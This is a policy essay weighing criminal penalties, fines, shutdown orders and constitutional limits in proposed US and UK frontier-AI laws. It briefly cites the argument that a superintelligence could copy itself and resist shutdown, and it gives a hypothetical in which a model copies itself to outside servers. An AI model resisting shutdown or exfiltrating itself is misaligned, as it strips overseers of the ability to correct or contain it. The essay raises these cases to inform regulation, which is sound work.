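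Criminal law may already apply to some orders about frontier models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), records that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive barring non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. If officials issued it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, anyone who wilfully broke it could face up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the US Ban Act.

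Supporters and opponents of criminal penalties therefore disagree mostly about when criminal liability should begin. Under a civil regime, a developer usually receives a specific order before anyone risks prison, whereas the British and American bans allow prosecution for violating the statute without a prior order.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Supporters of a ban argue that society cannot wait for a disaster and then punish those responsible. Des Browne, a former British Defence Secretary, makes this case in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank. Browne argues that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, whereas a superintelligence could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down, so humanity would not get a second chance. Browne wants Britain to ban the development of superintelligence but does not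 discuss prison terms.

Criminal trials are a slow way to prevent harm. Prosecutors may need years to get a conviction, while a training run can finish in months. An official can order a company to stop the same day. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, takes this approach. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, and would make companies build the technical means to do so, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

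Shutdown powers are also politically difficult. CSIS notes that a "kill switch" duty was among the most controversial parts of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all leave it out.

An order also needs a penalty to enforce it, which is why the 2024 CAIP bill and the July FRONTIER Act both make defiance a crime. Mowshowitz defended the CAIP felonies by arguing that the stakes were high and enforcement needed "teeth". Officials can also halt only the projects they know about, and the fear of prison might discourage someone from starting a secret one.

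The case for a narrow crime of knowingly defying a stop order is strong, because the penalty makes the order more effective and applies only to people who were warned. The case is weaker for punishing people who never received an order, unless they are hiding their work.

### Damages that nobody can collect

FLI's strict liability bill begins with the finding that no individual victim or business customer could "absorb or insure against" a catastrophe caused by AI. The bill would therefore make the developer pay. But the developer may not have enough money either, which weakens its incentive to be careful.

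Take a company worth $50 billion that is about to train a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. Then

expected harm to society = 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

expected cost to the company = 1% × $50 billion = $500 million.

Because the company can lose only what it has, it would have no financial reason to spend more than $500 million on removing the risk, although society would benefit if it spent almost twenty times as much. In 1985 the economist Steven Shavell argued that prison can be justified in such cases, because the threat of losing money is too weak to deter people who could cause harm far greater than their wealth. Compulsory insurance, which the CAIP bill would allow as a permit condition, would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

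Criminal law avoids the problem by punishing dangerous conduct before any harm occurs. But the statute must describe that conduct in advance, and a vague description may deter lawful research. A security researcher in Britain who cannot tell whether a project would "materially" improve a model's hacking may drop it, even if a court would have found it legal.

Definitions can also change after a law passes. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, called the CAIP bill the most authoritarian technology legislation of his career and objected especially to its rulemaking powers. Normally, if Congress rejects an agency's rule, the agency cannot reissue it in substantially the same form. Under the CAIP bill, which includes criminal penalties, changing one important threshold or consequence by 20 per cent would be enough to make it a different rule.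 If Congress rejected a permit threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the agency could try again at 1.2 × 10^24. Mowshowitz agreed with the objection, called the clause "clearly shenanigans" and wanted it removed.

Because the CAIP felonies require knowledge, Mowshowitz did not expect them to frighten honest developers. His reasoning is fair for the CAIP bill but not for the US Ban Act or the British draft, which also punish recklessness.

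Even a narrow criminal offence can dominate the debate over a bill. Early versions of SB 1047 required developers to certify their safety plans under penalty of perjury. Perjury covers only deliberate lies, but opponents warned that start-up founders could go to jail. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, said they had misrepresented the clause, but he replaced it with civil penalties in August 2024. Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

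### Fines as a business expense

Some judges doubt that fines deter rich companies. In 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, asked Judge Jed Rakoff to approve a settlement with Citigroup that included a $95 million penalty. Rakoff called the penalty "pocket change" for a bank of that size and refused. An appeals court later held that he had been too strict.

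Penalties under the RAISE Act are open to the same criticism. The $1 million maximum for a first violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the Act covers, with revenue just above $500 million. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.005 per cent, or about 26 minutes of revenue.

But lawmakers can make fines much larger. The July FRONTIER Act's highest tier of regulation starts at revenue of $5 billion over three years, or about $4.6 million a day. A company at that level that defied an emergency order could owe $10 million a day, more than twice its daily revenue. Even a company with revenue of $20 billion a year would owe about 18 per cent of its daily revenue for each day of defiance. This argument supports bigger fines at least as much as prison.

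Either penalty might persuade a company to move abroad, a worry Greg Allen raised about a ban on open models. Prison may be a stronger reason to leave, because a company can pay its engineers' fines but cannot go to prison for them. Moving would protect the engineers from the British draft unless a substantial part of the work stayed in the United Kingdom.

Civil liability can apply where a product is sold more easily than criminal liability can. FLI's strict liability bill applies if the harm falls on a resident of the state or if people can use the model there, regardless of where the developer trained it. If Texas passed the bill, a developer in Singapore that sold its model in Texas could face a lawsuit there. Collecting damages might be difficult if the developer had no property in the United States.

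Supporters of a ban reply that a national law is only a first step. Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere, an aim that the British and American bills share. Until such an agreement exists, the objection is still sound for work that can easily move abroad.

### Punishing the person who decides

Shareholders bear most of the cost of a company's fine, though they may have known nothing about the offence, whereas a prison sentence punishes the person who committed it. In 2015 Sally Yates, then the US Deputy Attorney General, told federal prosecutors that holding individuals accountable was one of the most effective ways to combat corporate misconduct. An AI executive who expects a bonus for releasing a powerful model may care more about a small chance of prison than about a large fine for the company.

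People who fear prison may also hide their mistakes, a problem the aviation industry has argued about for decades. In 2006 the Flight Safety Foundation and three other aviation bodies issued a joint resolution against most prosecutions after air accidents, because they thought the threat discouraged people from giving investigators the information needed to prevent future accidents. They made an exception for sabotage and for wilful or especially reckless conduct.

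An AI company has similar reasons to want candour. An engineer might discover that a model has been copying itself to outside servers because she set its permissions wrongly. Her colleagues may still be able to delete the copies if she reports it within an hour, but calling a lawyer first may delay them by a day.

ControlAI answers with the self-reporting scheme in the UK Security Bill, although careless developers would not be assured of protection. New York's RAISE Act is gentler but offers no immunity. It exempts incident reports from public records requests, but the state office that receives them must consider passing them to the Attorney General. The penalties fall on the company, though, so the engineer has less to fear for herself.

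Sentencing only people who act knowingly would keep most of the deterrent and reduce the incentive to hide accidents. The aviation bodies' exception for wilful and extremely reckless conduct is a sensible model.

### Whether a permit would be an unconstitutional prior restraint

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 CAIP bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint stops people from speaking or publishing until an official allows it, instead of punishing them afterwards. American courts presume that such restraints violate the First Amendment. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

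Duffield's one-sentence statement probably rests on the argument that computer code expresses ideas, so writing and sharing a model is a form of speech. The CAIP bill forbids anyone to train, possess or release a high-concern model without a permit. Officials may consider the applicant's reputation when deciding on a permit, so by this reasoning they could silence developers they dislike before those developers publish anything.

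Mowshowitz replied without addressing the legal argument. He said he had guessed that Duffield came from Cato or the magazine *Reason*, and complained that such critics "cry wolf" about every bill. He wanted experts who could distinguish a law that courts would certainly strike down from one that was merely doubtful. He accepted that the critics often identify real problems. His complaint is about their reliability, so Duffield could still be right about this bill.

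Courts have given Duffield some support. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government required an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court in California held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because programmers use source code to communicate ideas and officials had too much discretion. The court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government then relaxed its rules and the judges never issued a final ruling.

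Later decisions gave the government more room to regulate what code does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code but said judges must also consider its practical function. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court in New York upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but held that the law targeted its ability to unlock DVDs rather than any idea it expressed.

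None of these cases concerned training an AI model. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Courts could also distinguish between the four CAIP permits:

- The hardware permit regulates machines, so a free speech challenge would probably fail.
- The training permit mostly regulates a physical process with dangerous results, although a developer could argue that it prevents the creation of something expressive.
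- The permits for model weights and deployment are more vulnerable, because they can prevent publication. But weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads source code, so the reasoning in *Bernstein* applies to them less well.

If a court treated a model as speech, the permit process would need strong safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt court review and a burden of proof on the censor. The CAIP bill provides a 60-day deadline and appeals, but developers have to show that they deserve a permit. The bill would also bar courts from weakening a stricter safety rule without clear and convincing evidence that doing so would create no major security risk or that the agency had exceeded its authority. Mowshowitz disliked that clause, and his first instinct was that a judge would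 laugh at it.

The drafters anticipated a constitutional challenge and included a clause asking judges to amend any provision they found unconstitutional instead of striking it out. Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, read this as saying that AI is too frightening for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz thought the clause was good law. American judges would probably refuse the request, especially if the provision defined a crime. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a criminal ban on videos of animal cruelty and refused to rewrite it to make it constitutional.

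Duffield's objection is therefore too broad as a criticism of the whole bill, but it is a serious objection to the rules on publishing weights. A statute that punished only knowingly defying an order to stop a training run would be easier to defend, because it would not require everyone to get permission first.

### How governments, companies and the public have responded

According to Figueiredo, the British government said that a ban on superintelligence was not the "right approach". The remark was about the whole UK Security Bill, so it does not show what ministers think of a life sentence for AI developers.

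The Trump administration has relied mainly on testing and audits. According to CSIS, an executive order in June set up a voluntary system for companies to give the government access to models before release, and five leading developers had agreements with a federal testing centre. By December, Hashim and colleagues described approval before release as the administration's current approach. A White House task force had also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

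No leading AI company appears to have taken a public position on the prison terms in either bill. When Sanders introduced his bill, technology chief executives were urging the United Nations to act, according to the full headline of Barrett (2026), *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Some companies would probably fight criminal penalties hard. New York's legislators dropped mandatory outside evaluations from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and those are a much lighter burden than the risk of prison.

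Many groups that want strong regulation have not made prison a priority. On 16 September, after the US Ban Act was announced but before it was introduced, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) sent a letter to Senate leaders with FLI, Consumer Reports and other organisations. They wrote that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The letter's minimum demands were binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of stronger state laws, and it did not ask for criminal penalties.

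Public opinion on prison terms is largely unknown, because no published poll appears to have asked specifically about criminal penalties for AI developers. A poll published by Transformer, the newsletter that Hashim edits, found that voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown in AI, but someone who wants a slowdown may still prefer fines or shutdown orders to prison. A useful poll would describe the offense, since voters might want prison for an executive who ignored an emergency order but not for an engineer who trained a coding assistant above a compute threshold.
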